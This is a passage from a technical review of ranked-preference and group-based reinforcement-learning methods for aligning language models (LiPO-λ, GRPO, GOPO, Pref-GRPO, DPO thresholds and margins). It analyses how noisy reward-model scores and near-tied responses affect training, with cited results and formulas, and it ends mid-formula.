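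In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested LiPO-λ on T5 models, which are small and old by current standards. They trained the models on lists of eight responses for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The table shows how often each of two judges preferred the 770-million-parameter model's response to the reference answer. The judges were the reward model that produced the labels and PaLM 2, a separate language model.

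| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Assistant, reward model | Assistant, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Cross-entropy on each label | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Softmax over the list | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
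| Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| Lambda | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The lambda loss came first in every column. It clearly led the pairwise logistic loss on the assistant task, by 3.1 points as judged by PaLM 2. On summaries it led by 1.2 points, and the 95% intervals, each about ±1 point, overlapped.

The reward-model columns are less trustworthy because the same model labelled the data and was used to choose which training checkpoint to keep. A loss could do well there by copying the reward model's errors. But human raters also preferred the lambda loss, choosing its summaries 40% of the time, compared with 19% for the pairwise loss and 16% for Plackett-Luce, and expressing no preference in the remaining cases. When the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model instead, the figures were 27%, 25% and 19%, so much of the advantage over the pairwise loss disappeared.

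When Liu and colleagues varied the list length on the summary task, only the lambda loss improved reliably as lists grew. This could be because longer lists bring more near-ties and the lambda weight reduces their influence, or because the weight makes better use of the clear differences.

In a more informative test of the weight itself, the researchers replaced the gain difference with a constant, then the discount difference, then both. The full weight worked best on both tasks. The gain difference is the only part of the weight that uses the label values, so the result supports keeping them. It does not show how much of the benefit came from giving wrong orders less weight.

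The paper assumes "reliable feedback from reward models". Its own reward model agreed with human preferences on 73.2% of held-out summary pairs and 69.8% of assistant pairs. Inconsistent human labels must explain some of the disagreement, but the rankings probably still contained many wrong orders. The lambda loss therefore worked with imperfect labels, but the experiments did not vary the amount of noise to test how much would make it fail.

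The only test with rank-only labels used human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, with three responses per prompt. With these labels, the lambda loss gives the pair of first and second responses 41% as much weight as the pair of first and third. It won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answer, while the pairwise loss won 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. With only 155 test prompts, the lead over the pairwise loss amounts to two or three prompts, so the result is too uncertain to show that this weighting is harmless.

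### Later losses based on NDCG

Two later methods train on a smooth approximation of NDCG itself, made by replacing hard ranks with probabilities or continuous values. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, a method also known as PPA, built lists of eight responses and labelled them with scores from ArmoRM, the reward model that was poorly calibrated in the *WildReward* tests. They compared the trained models with their starting points:

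| Loss | 0.5B model, preference model | 0.5B model, AlpacaEval | 7B model, preference model | 7B model, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, equal weights | 63.8% | 57.2% | 85.3% | 82.8% |
| Lambda | 62.3% | 58.7% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| Plackett-Luce | 63.0% | 57.1% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| Smooth NDCG | 64.3% | 61.6% | 85.0% | 87.5% |

The lambda loss beat equal weights when GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval, but not when the preference model did. LiPO's advantage therefore carried over only partly to these models and data.

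Zhao and colleagues found that performance tended to fall as the approximation came closer to true NDCG. They suggest that many good responses had similar labels, and that forcing them into strict steps made some of them less likely. Errors in near-ties could produce the same drop in performance. But a closer approximation also has more flat regions where the gradient is zero, which could explain the drop without any noise. Replacing the exponential gain with the plain label made little difference, as one would expect for labels between 0 and 1.

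Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, reported a larger gain for their method, DRPO. On an assistant task with a 1.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DRPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for LiPO-λ and 56.2% for the pairwise loss. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a different dataset, DRPO's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.5%, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ.

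DRPO also replaces the implicit reward with the response's average log-probability per token, plus a margin that depends on rank. The margin requires a larger gap between responses that are further apart in the ranking. Its basic step is the same for every pair of neighbours, whether their scores differ by 0.001 or by 1. The margin therefore brings back some of the problem with using only ranks, even though DRPO's gains use the label values.

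The choice of discount seems to matter less than the choice of labels. Zhou and colleagues tried four discounts with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, from a gentle 1/√rank to a steep 1/rank². GPT-4's preference rates ranged only from 40.4% to 43.4%, each with an uncertainty of four or five points.

*Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Dynamic Preference Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses lambda for the importance of separate goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Despite the similar name, its loss has no rank discount. It trains the model to match a target probability for each response. If those targets come from a softmax over scores, as in the paper's theoretical analysis, A and B have targets of 0.35 and 0.32. Swapping these targets changes each response's gradient by only about 0.03, so this loss is also insensitive to a wrong order when the scores are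 close.

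## Rewards rescaled or ranked within a group

Group-based reinforcement learning gives each response a weight of its own, called an advantage, and calculates it from the scores of the whole group. A positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. In GRPO, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score of the K responses to the prompt and sd(r) is their standard deviation.

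Subtracting the mean credits a response only for being better than the others, so an easy prompt does not make every response more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on models that zoom into large images, proves that with this division, multiplying all the scores in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, and the average squared advantage in a group is always 1 unless all the scores are equal. A group of responses with nearly equal scores therefore produces updates as large as a group with clear differences.

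The running example shows the effect. The table treats the true qualities of A, B, C and D as if they were exact scores.

| Response | Score | GRPO, all four | GRPO, without D | Evenly spaced ranks, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +0.70 | +1.22 | +1.34 |
| B | 1.9 | +0.58 | 0 | +0.45 |
| C | 1.8 | +0.45 | −1.22 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.73 | | −1.34 |

With D in the group, the standard deviation is 0.83, and the gap of 0.1 between A and B becomes 0.12 in advantage. Without D, the standard deviation is 0.08, and the same gap becomes 1.22. Removing D also makes training discourage C instead of encouraging it, although C itself has not changed. If training uses ranks instead, it discourages C even when D is present.

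Groups without a D probably become more common as training goes on. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. They argue that a model's responses become more alike as it improves, so a judge's scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When they scored one group repeatedly, the noise was about as large as the spread between responses.

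Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, counted such groups over a full 1,500-step training run. In about 8.5% of groups, the standard deviation was less than 0.15 times that of all scores at the same step, and this share hardly changed during the run. Their reward model was unusual because it was trained only to tell a teacher model's responses from a student's. They prove that, for a given average student score, this objective is best satisfied when all the student's responses score the same. An ordinary reward model may produce fewer groups with such a small spread.

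### How small a difference is enough

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, worked out an extreme case. Suppose that seven of eight responses have equal scores and the eighth scores higher by δ. The eighth is then 7δ/8 above the mean, and the sample standard deviation is δ/√8. The δ cancels, so the advantage is 7/√8, or 2.47, however small the difference. The other seven each get −0.35. (The formula used in the table above divides by K instead of K − 1 when computing the variance, which gives 2.65.)

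In practice, software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which also shrinks the advantage when the difference is very small. With the constant of 0.0001 that Li and colleagues used, a difference of 0.01 gives an advantage of 2.41, 0.001 gives 1.93 and 0.0001 gives 0.65. Reward-model scores usually vary by much more than that, so the constant offers little protection.

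This problem hardly arises when rewards can only be 0 or 1, as in the mathematical work that GRPO came from. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), rewards in a group of up to 16 responses that includes both right and wrong answers have a standard deviation of at least 0.24. For such groups of eight, Li and colleagues calculate that the largest standard deviation is only 1.51 times the smallest.

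Adding a small term to a 0-or-1 reward removes this safeguard. *ViRA* gives the example of a reward for correctness with a small penalty for each extra zoom. If twelve answers are all correct and one of them used an extra zoom, that answer gets an advantage of −3.18, computed with the sample standard deviation, which is the same advantage it would get if it were the only wrong answer.

### How often the advantage has the wrong sign

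An error in the scores does most damage when it makes training discourage a response that it should encourage, or the reverse. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derived how often this happens when errors are independent and normal. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation ω from the group mean, the probability of the correct sign is

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\omega/\eta}{\sqrt{1-1/K}}\right).$$

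The square root appears because a response's own error also moves the group mean slightly. The ratio ω/η equals $\sqrt{R/(1-R)}$, so the result can be stated in terms of reliability. The last column of the next table covers a response drawn at random. Its true and observed distances from the group mean have correlation √R, so the arccosine formula for wrongly ordered pairs applies too.

| Reliability R | Wrong sign, one ω from the mean, K = 8 | Wrong sign, random response |
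|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 10% |

A reliable reward model gets the sign of an advantage wrong almost only for responses close to the group mean, where advantages are usually small. An unreliable one also gets it wrong for responses that are clearly better or worse than average.

With noise η = 0.5, A gets a negative advantage in 9% of groups that include D and in 40% of groups that contain only A, B and C. Removing the division by the standard deviation would not change these percentages, because the division never changes an advantage's sign. The division does change how much the errors count, since with it GRPO gives both kinds of group the same average squared advantage.

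Zheng and colleagues also measured noise in three judge models. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the wording or order but not the content. For medium and good plans for eight people, the variance in scores averaged 1.10 across these versions and 0.42 when the judges scored the same text repeatedly. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, gave identical scores on every repeat, but its variance across versions was as high as 1.72. An auditor who estimated η by rescoring the same text would have concluded that this judge had no noise.

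They traced part of the variation to changes in how much weight the judge gave each traveller. With eight travellers, these changes moved a score by 14% of a standard deviation on average, which they concluded could reverse the sign of some advantages. But that standard deviation is across versions of a single plan. Plans in a real training group could vary more or less, so the figure does not show how often signs would reverse.

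### Training without the division

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three common methods by how they treat the group standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO excludes groups in which every reward is the same from training. This filter works well with 0-or-1 rewards, but it would remove few near-ties when scores have many decimal places.

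Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the division with a noisy reward model, in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, multiplies the quality reward by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward model scored quality. They tried three rewards, each with and without the division, and GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

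| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, with division | AlpacaEval 2, without | Arena-Hard, with division | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × variety of wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × variety of meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division raised five of the six scores. The sixth, Arena-Hard, fell by 0.9 points, well within the uncertainty of about 3 to 4 points on each Arena-Hard score. The division had little effect in the team's mathematics experiments, where rewards were 0 or 1 and contained no noise.

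Their explanation is that when noise makes up most of the variance in a group's scores, the division scales the noise up to full size. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not vary the amount of noise. Removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates. Li and colleagues point out in their recommendation study that the Adam optimiser cancels out an overall change of scale, but the balance between the reward and the penalty for leaving the reference model still shifts. Some of the gain could have come from that shift.

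*To Critic Or Not To Critic* found that the division had almost no effect in control tasks, which are simulated problems such as balancing a pendulum. Average scores with and without the division were within 0.003 of each other except in one pendulum task, where the version with the division scored lower. The division therefore seems to matter mainly when scores are both continuous and noisy.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a more visible failure in image generation. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on groups of eight images with two reward models that score each image separately, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, scores kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images slowly turned unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an "illusory advantage", in which the scores in a group are so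 close together that dividing by their standard deviation exaggerates trivial differences.

HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores and failed sooner, as this explanation predicts. But random noise alone would not make images consistently darker, so a reward model must have scored darker images at least slightly higher. The division makes such a bias more harmful. When images are otherwise equal, even a small bias decides their order, and the division gives that order full weight in every near-tied group. Wang and colleagues did not train a version without the division, so their results do not show how much of the failure it caused.

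### One scale for the whole batch

A developer can divide all advantages by the standard deviation of the scores in the whole batch instead of by each group's own standard deviation. This keeps the size of updates steady and preserves the difference between groups with a large spread and groups with a small one. The recommendation study shows that a group's total squared advantage is then proportional to its variance. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation makes that total the same for every group.

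Suppose half of the prompts have responses that truly vary in quality, with ω = 1, the other half have responses tied in quality, and η = 0.5 for all prompts. The tied groups supply 50% of the total squared advantage under group scaling and 17% under batch scaling. Their share stays above zero under batch scaling because noise spreads their scores, and a single scale cannot remove that spread.

Batch scaling works less well if the noise differs between prompts. If a judge is erratic on poetry but consistent on arithmetic, for example, the poetry groups get extra weight because of their noise. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a model to choose among other models for each query, multiplies a group's advantages by the ratio of the group's standard deviation to the batch average. It limits how large or small this ratio can be, which stops an unusually noisy group from dominating. But ReCal treats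 a large spread as a sign that the query is informative, which is right only if true differences cause most of the spread.

The evidence on which scaling trains better models is mixed. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books or music in answer to requests on Reddit. The standard method compared each list with the titles that one randomly chosen commenter had suggested to set its reward. The random choice of commenter accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages on their main dataset. Averaging the reward over all the commenters removed that noise but produced fractional rewards, which group scaling can amplify. If only one of 40 commenters had named a title, a list containing it could get the same advantage as if all 40 had named it.

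On a 2-billion-parameter model, the averaged reward nevertheless did better with group scaling, recovering 22.5% of the titles that people had suggested, compared with 22.0% under batch scaling. The researchers describe the amplification as a worst case. But in a run on a 3-billion-parameter model without their control on list length, training with averaged rewards and group scaling became unstable after about 850 steps.

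With the original 0-or-1 rewards, neither scaling was consistently better. Group scaling scored higher in six of ten combinations of model and dataset, usually by less than 0.6 points. Near-ties between responses of similar quality are a different problem from disagreement among commenters, so these results do not establish which scaling is better with an ordinary reward model.

### Replacing scores with ranks or win rates

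Three methods still compare responses within a group but discard the sizes of the scores. GOPO, from Choi and colleagues, gives the best response an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. ArenaRL holds a tournament among the responses, converts the final ranks to evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1, and standardises those as GRPO does. Pref-GRPO has a judge compare every pair of images and uses each image's share of wins as its reward.

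If the comparisons contain no ties or cycles, the shares of wins are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so Pref-GRPO and ArenaRL give identical advantages. GOPO's advantages are the same numbers multiplied by a constant, which is 1.31 for a group of eight. With only two responses, ordinary GRPO also depends only on rank, since the advantages are +1 and −1 however far apart the rewards are.

Ranks help when one score is badly wrong. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives B a score of 10. The mean rises to 3.45, and GRPO gives A, the best response, an advantage of −0.38. With ranks, B comes first with an advantage of +1.34, but A's advantage stays positive at +0.45. An error in one score, however large, can move that response no higher than first place, and it moves each of the other responses by at most one place.

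Ranks also stay the same if a reward model stretches one part of its scale, for example by spreading good responses over five points and poor ones over half a point. Choi and colleagues trust the order of rewards more than their sizes because reward models learn from comparisons. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between rewards, and in the *WildReward* tests, larger gaps went with more accurate orders.

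All three methods beat GRPO in their own experiments, though each comparison changed more than the use of ranks.

**GOPO.** Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GOPO and GRPO, using eight responses per prompt, and had GPT-5 compare the two methods' outputs at the same training step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on conversation. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. However, with groups of eight, its average squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO. The researchers note that this produces larger gradients and moves the model away from its reference faster, so larger updates could explain part of the speedup.

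Zhang and colleagues used ArenaRL to train an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips. It won 41.8% of comparisons with a baseline, while a model trained with GRPO won 16.4%, no more than before reinforcement learning. The ArenaRL judge received each agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, but the GRPO judge received only the answer, so the improvement could come from better information as well as from ranking. The gap was wider on research tasks, at 64.3% to 25.2%, counting only the tasks on which each model gave a valid answer. It was smaller on writing benchmarks, with average scores of 80.3 and 73.6.

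**Pref-GRPO.** Wang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because they separated the effect of relative rewards from the effect of a new judge. They measured how well images matched their prompts on their own benchmark:

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| The same scores, converted to win rates | 64.3 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares images in pairs | 69.5 |

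Converting the scores to win rates added 0.7 points, and the pairwise judge, which saw both images at once, added another 5.1. The conversion also greatly reduced the drift toward dark images, a benefit the benchmark score does not fully reflect.

Better comparisons take more computing time. For groups of eight, scoring took 3 seconds per training step with separate scores and 7 seconds with pairwise judgments. For groups of 16, separate scores took 5 seconds and pairwise judgments took 22. ArenaRL saves time by first comparing each response with a reference response and then running a knockout tournament. For eight responses, this takes 14 comparisons instead of 28. Models trained this way won 32.5% of comparisons with the baseline, and models trained by comparing every pair won 32.9%.

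Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, point out that win rates within a group always add up to the same total. The average reward therefore stays at one half even if every response improves. Beating the other responses is a reasonable aim when the judge is right, but developers who train on ranks or win rates need a separate measure of progress, such as scores on held-out prompts.

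### Do ranks help when responses are tied?

Ranks do not help when all the responses in a group are nearly equal. If the group contains only A, B and C, standardised ranks give them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same values as GRPO. Eight equally good responses with slightly different scores get the same set of rank advantages as eight responses that range from excellent to useless.

Choi and colleagues describe this as a strength. They write that other methods drop prompts whose rewards barely vary, while "we amplify even small but reliable ordinal differences". But the order of responses in a near-tie is not reliable, and none of the GOPO experiments tested groups of tied responses separately.

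Ranks can do worse than scores when only some of the responses are tied. The next table shows how often each response in the four-response example gets an advantage with the wrong sign, relative to the group's true mean quality, with normal noise of η = 0.5.

| Response | Scores, as in GRPO | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 25% |
| B | 14% | 33% |
| C | 19% | 42% |
| D | less than 0.1% | less than 1% |

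D pulls the mean score well below the scores of A, B and C, so advantages computed from scores are usually positive for all three. Advantages computed from ranks are always negative for half of the group, so training has to discourage one of the three good responses along with D, and noise largely determines which one. Groups with a long tail of poor responses, like those that Aouad and colleagues examined, would often have this problem.

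The errors partly cancel over many such groups. The average rank advantages are +0.60 for A, +0.44 for B, +0.29 for C and −1.33 for D. They are in the right order and close to the advantages that the true qualities would give. As with the Plackett-Luce loss, random noise therefore mostly adds variance to the updates, while a consistent bias does not cancel.

When every response in a group has the same score, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. GOPO's formula needs a strict order, so its result depends on how the software breaks ties. If tied responses keep their input order, the first gets +2 and the last gets −2 even though their scores are equal. A developer can avoid this by letting equal responses share a rank, and some newer reward models can also output a tie.

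Increasing the spread of the scores does not solve the problem either. Cui and colleagues trained their reward model to give each group a standard deviation close to a fixed target. The share of groups with a very small spread fell from about 8.5% to less than 2%, and the rest of these groups consisted of eight identical responses. The student models improved, so some of the added spread probably reflected real differences in quality. But the method trains the reward model to score responses differently in every group, even when they are equally good, so a wide spread is no longer evidence that the responses differ in quality.

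Pairwise judgments contain a useful signal about ties, which the standard formula removes. Suppose a judge cannot tell eight responses apart and in effect tosses a separate coin for each pair. Most responses then win about half of their comparisons, and the variance of the win rates is on average one third of what a strict order would give. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales these differences back up to full size, and so does sorting the responses into ranks. Subtracting the mean without dividing would keep the updates for such groups smaller. This works only if the judge's verdicts on close pairs are inconsistent, because a judge that always prefers the longer response will produce a strict order however similar the responses are. Some variants of GRPO instead give less weight to rewards estimated to be uncertain.

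## Dropping close pairs and setting margins

The simplest way to keep noise in near-ties out of training is to set a threshold and drop every pair whose scores differ by less. A gentler approach keeps all the pairs but sets a margin, which controls how far apart training should push the two responses.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold follows from the earlier formula for an observed gap. If a developer accepts a chance ε that a pair exactly at the threshold is in the wrong order, the smallest gap to keep is

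$$t = \frac{\eta\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{R}}\; z_{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − ε. With η = 0.5, R = 0.8 and ε = 10%, z is 1.28 and t is 1.01, or about twice the noise. A developer who has fitted a logistic accuracy curve with slope a can use t = log((1 − ε)/ε)/a instead.

Pairs above the threshold are less likely to be in the wrong order than pairs at it, so the average error rate among the kept pairs is much lower than ε. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, a threshold of 1.01 keeps 52% of pairs and lowers the share in the wrong order from 15% to 2.5%. This removes about 91% of the wrongly ordered pairs, but also 40% of the correctly ordered ones. A threshold of 0.5 keeps 75% of pairs and leaves 7% of them in the wrong order, which may be better when data are scarce.

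### Pairs inside a ranked list

In a loss that sums one term per pair, dropping a pair means omitting its term. Suppose that A, B, C and D receive scores equal to their true qualities of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.0. The threshold of 1.01 removes the three pairs among A, B and C and keeps the three that involve D. With all six pairs, the first training step pushes C's implicit reward down, because C loses to both A and B. With only the three remaining pairs, the same step pushes the implicit rewards of A, B and C up equally.

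The Plackett-Luce loss has no term for B and C alone. The stage that picks B compares it with C and D together, so deleting that stage would also lose the reliable comparison between B and D. A developer could instead remove from each pool the responses that score too close to the winner. In this example, that leaves A, B and C each competing only with D, which is the filtered pairwise loss again, and the product of the factors is no longer the probability of a ranking.

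One can also keep only the lists in which every neighbouring gap is large. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used lists of five responses and required a gap of at least 0.5 between all neighbours, which left 2,279 prompts, 1,675 of them for training. This rule discards a much larger share of lists as they get longer. With normally distributed scores and R = 0.8, the threshold of 1.01 would keep about 1% of four-response lists and about 1 in 3,000 five-response lists. A likelihood that allows ties can keep the lists this rule would discard.

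### What filtering costs

A threshold shrinks the dataset and also changes its makeup. Most of the surviving pairs come from prompts whose responses vary widely in quality, and the losing response in those pairs is often plainly bad. In the example, D loses all three pairs. Training on such pairs can teach the model to avoid bad answers, but little about what separates a good answer from a slightly better one.

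A threshold also fails to remove pairs that the reward model misranks by a wide margin. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, so any reasonable threshold would keep the pair.

Dropping close pairs concentrates consistent biases in the pairs that remain. The earlier judge, with η = 0.5, adds 0.5 points to the longer of two equally good answers. Without a threshold, it ranks the longer answer first 76% of the time. With a threshold of 1.01, a quarter of such pairs remain, and the longer answer ranks first in 94% of them.

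Checking the gap with a second reward model helps if the two models have different biases. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs chosen for their large gaps under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark accuracy. Its selection method, BeeS, therefore gives low priority to a pair if any of several reward sources scores the two responses close together. One source is the implicit reward of a small model trained with DPO.

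### Experiments with large and small gaps

Deng and colleagues also tested gap size directly. Their gap is the reward model's score for the response labelled as better minus its score for the other. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways from three datasets, and GPT-4 judged the results.

| Training pairs | Summaries | Assistant dialogue | UltraFeedback |
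|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on near-ties did worse than training on random pairs on all three datasets. Training on pairs with large score gaps did much better on two of them, but slightly worse than random on dialogue, where the full dataset did best. Deng and colleagues suggest that the reward model was scoring a kind of preference it had not learned. How well selection by gap works depends on how accurate the scores are.

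Other studies also found that pairs with small score gaps work poorly for DPO. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and paired them by position in the score distribution. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a length-adjusted score of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave 34.6%. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest scored about 3 points lower than the first method, and the researchers suspect overfitting because the training loss was unusually low. For image generators, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on pairs with the largest gaps worked best, training on those with the smallest gaps worked worst, and training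 on all pairs fell in between.

The exact threshold may matter little once the closest pairs are gone. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate responses from 0 to 6 and varied the minimum rating gap in a repeated form of DPO.

| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
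| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Dropping almost 99% of the pairs did no measurable harm. But each figure comes from a single run, and every run used a threshold, so the experiment does not show how much harm the closest pairs would have done.

Noise may not be the only reason close pairs do badly. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, an effect called likelihood displacement. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using DPO only for pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5. For the 7,387 closer pairs, they trained the model to imitate the higher-rated response without training it to avoid the other. This is sensible when two good answers are nearly tied, since imitating the worse one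 does little harm.

On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Raising the threshold to 1, which moved more pairs to imitation, cut the AlpacaEval score to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that a pair can be too hard for a model even when its label is right. They measured difficulty by training models on half the data and computing the DPO loss on the other half. Leaving out the hardest pairs helped, and larger models could use more of the data. The best share was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so the researchers conclude that label errors are not the main reason these pairs hurt training. This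 result rules out labels that are mostly backwards, but not labels that are mostly random, because random labels stay random when flipped.

### Studies that favour small gaps

Some studies recommend training on pairs with small gaps, but they don't measure the gap in reward model scores. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used the difference in implicit reward under a model already trained with DPO. They reason that DPO's gradient weight shrinks as this gap grows, so a model has more to learn from pairs with small gaps. This reasoning doesn't carry over to score gaps, because a pair can have a large score gap and a small implicit gap. This happens when the reward model scores one response much higher but the language model has not yet learned to prefer it. If training starts from the reference model, every pair has the same initial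 weight whatever its score gap, as Tsai and colleagues point out.

Qi and colleagues trained a model on the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest implicit gaps. It scored 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2, matching a model trained on the full dataset, while one trained on a random 10% scored 17.5%. On another dataset, Skywork, training on the selected pairs gave a score of 20.6%, compared with 18.1% for the full set.

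These results are hard to reconcile with those of Deng and colleagues. Qi and colleagues rank gaps by signed value, so their selection starts with the pairs where the trained model prefers the rejected response. When Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative implicit gaps, win rates fell to between 20% and 37%, far below random selection. Even pairs with implicit gaps near zero gave slightly worse results than random selection. The choice of model may explain part of the conflict. Qi and colleagues used a separate 8-billion-parameter model that had been through several rounds of DPO, while Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset in question.

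Huang and colleagues combine the two measures by subtracting the absolute implicit gap from the absolute score gap. A pair ranks highly if its score gap is large and its implicit gap is small. For two models, training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. It also beat selection by either gap alone. Using absolute values also lowers the rank of some pairs that the reward model orders confidently but wrongly. In the example with the incorrect answer, the implicit gap favored the correct answer by 5.5, so the pair scored only 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

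The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes selecting pairs with clear preferences from selecting pairs the trained model is uncertain about. The argument for keeping pairs with small gaps supports keeping those that are hard for the trained model, but not those that the reward model cannot order.

### Constant margins

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes several margin methods as one loss:

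$$L = -\log\sigma(s_w - s_l - m).$$

The margin m is the target gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient weight on the pair is $\sigma(m - (s_w - s_l))$, which equals 1/2 when the gap reaches m and keeps falling as the gap grows. Setting m = 0 gives the DPO loss.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) use the same margin, γ, for every pair. They also replace the implicit reward with β times the response's average log-probability per token. They recommend γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and β between 2.0 and 2.5.

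With a margin of 1, a pair at zero gap has a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.50 under DPO. The constant margin also raises the weight on clear pairs, but it requires the same gap for a near-tie as for a good answer paired with a bad one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) notes that the push to widen the gap stays strong even after the preferred response is already more probable. With γ = 1 and β = 2, the average log-probability per token must differ by 0.5 to meet the margin, so a typical token in the preferred response must be about 1.65 times as probable as a typical token in the other response.

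Random flips still keep the implicit gap between near-ties small when a margin is added, but the gap is larger than it would be otherwise. With a margin of 1, the opposing updates on A and B balance at a gap of about 0.41, compared with 0.22 without a margin.

Meng and colleagues found that quality improved and then declined as the margin grew. The best margin probably depends on the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which uses a margin to limit the influence of pairs that are already well separated, found that datasets with small reward gaps needed substantially different margins from datasets with large ones.

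### Margins that grow with the score gap

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, set the margin from the scores:

$$m = \alpha\, f(r_w - r_l),$$

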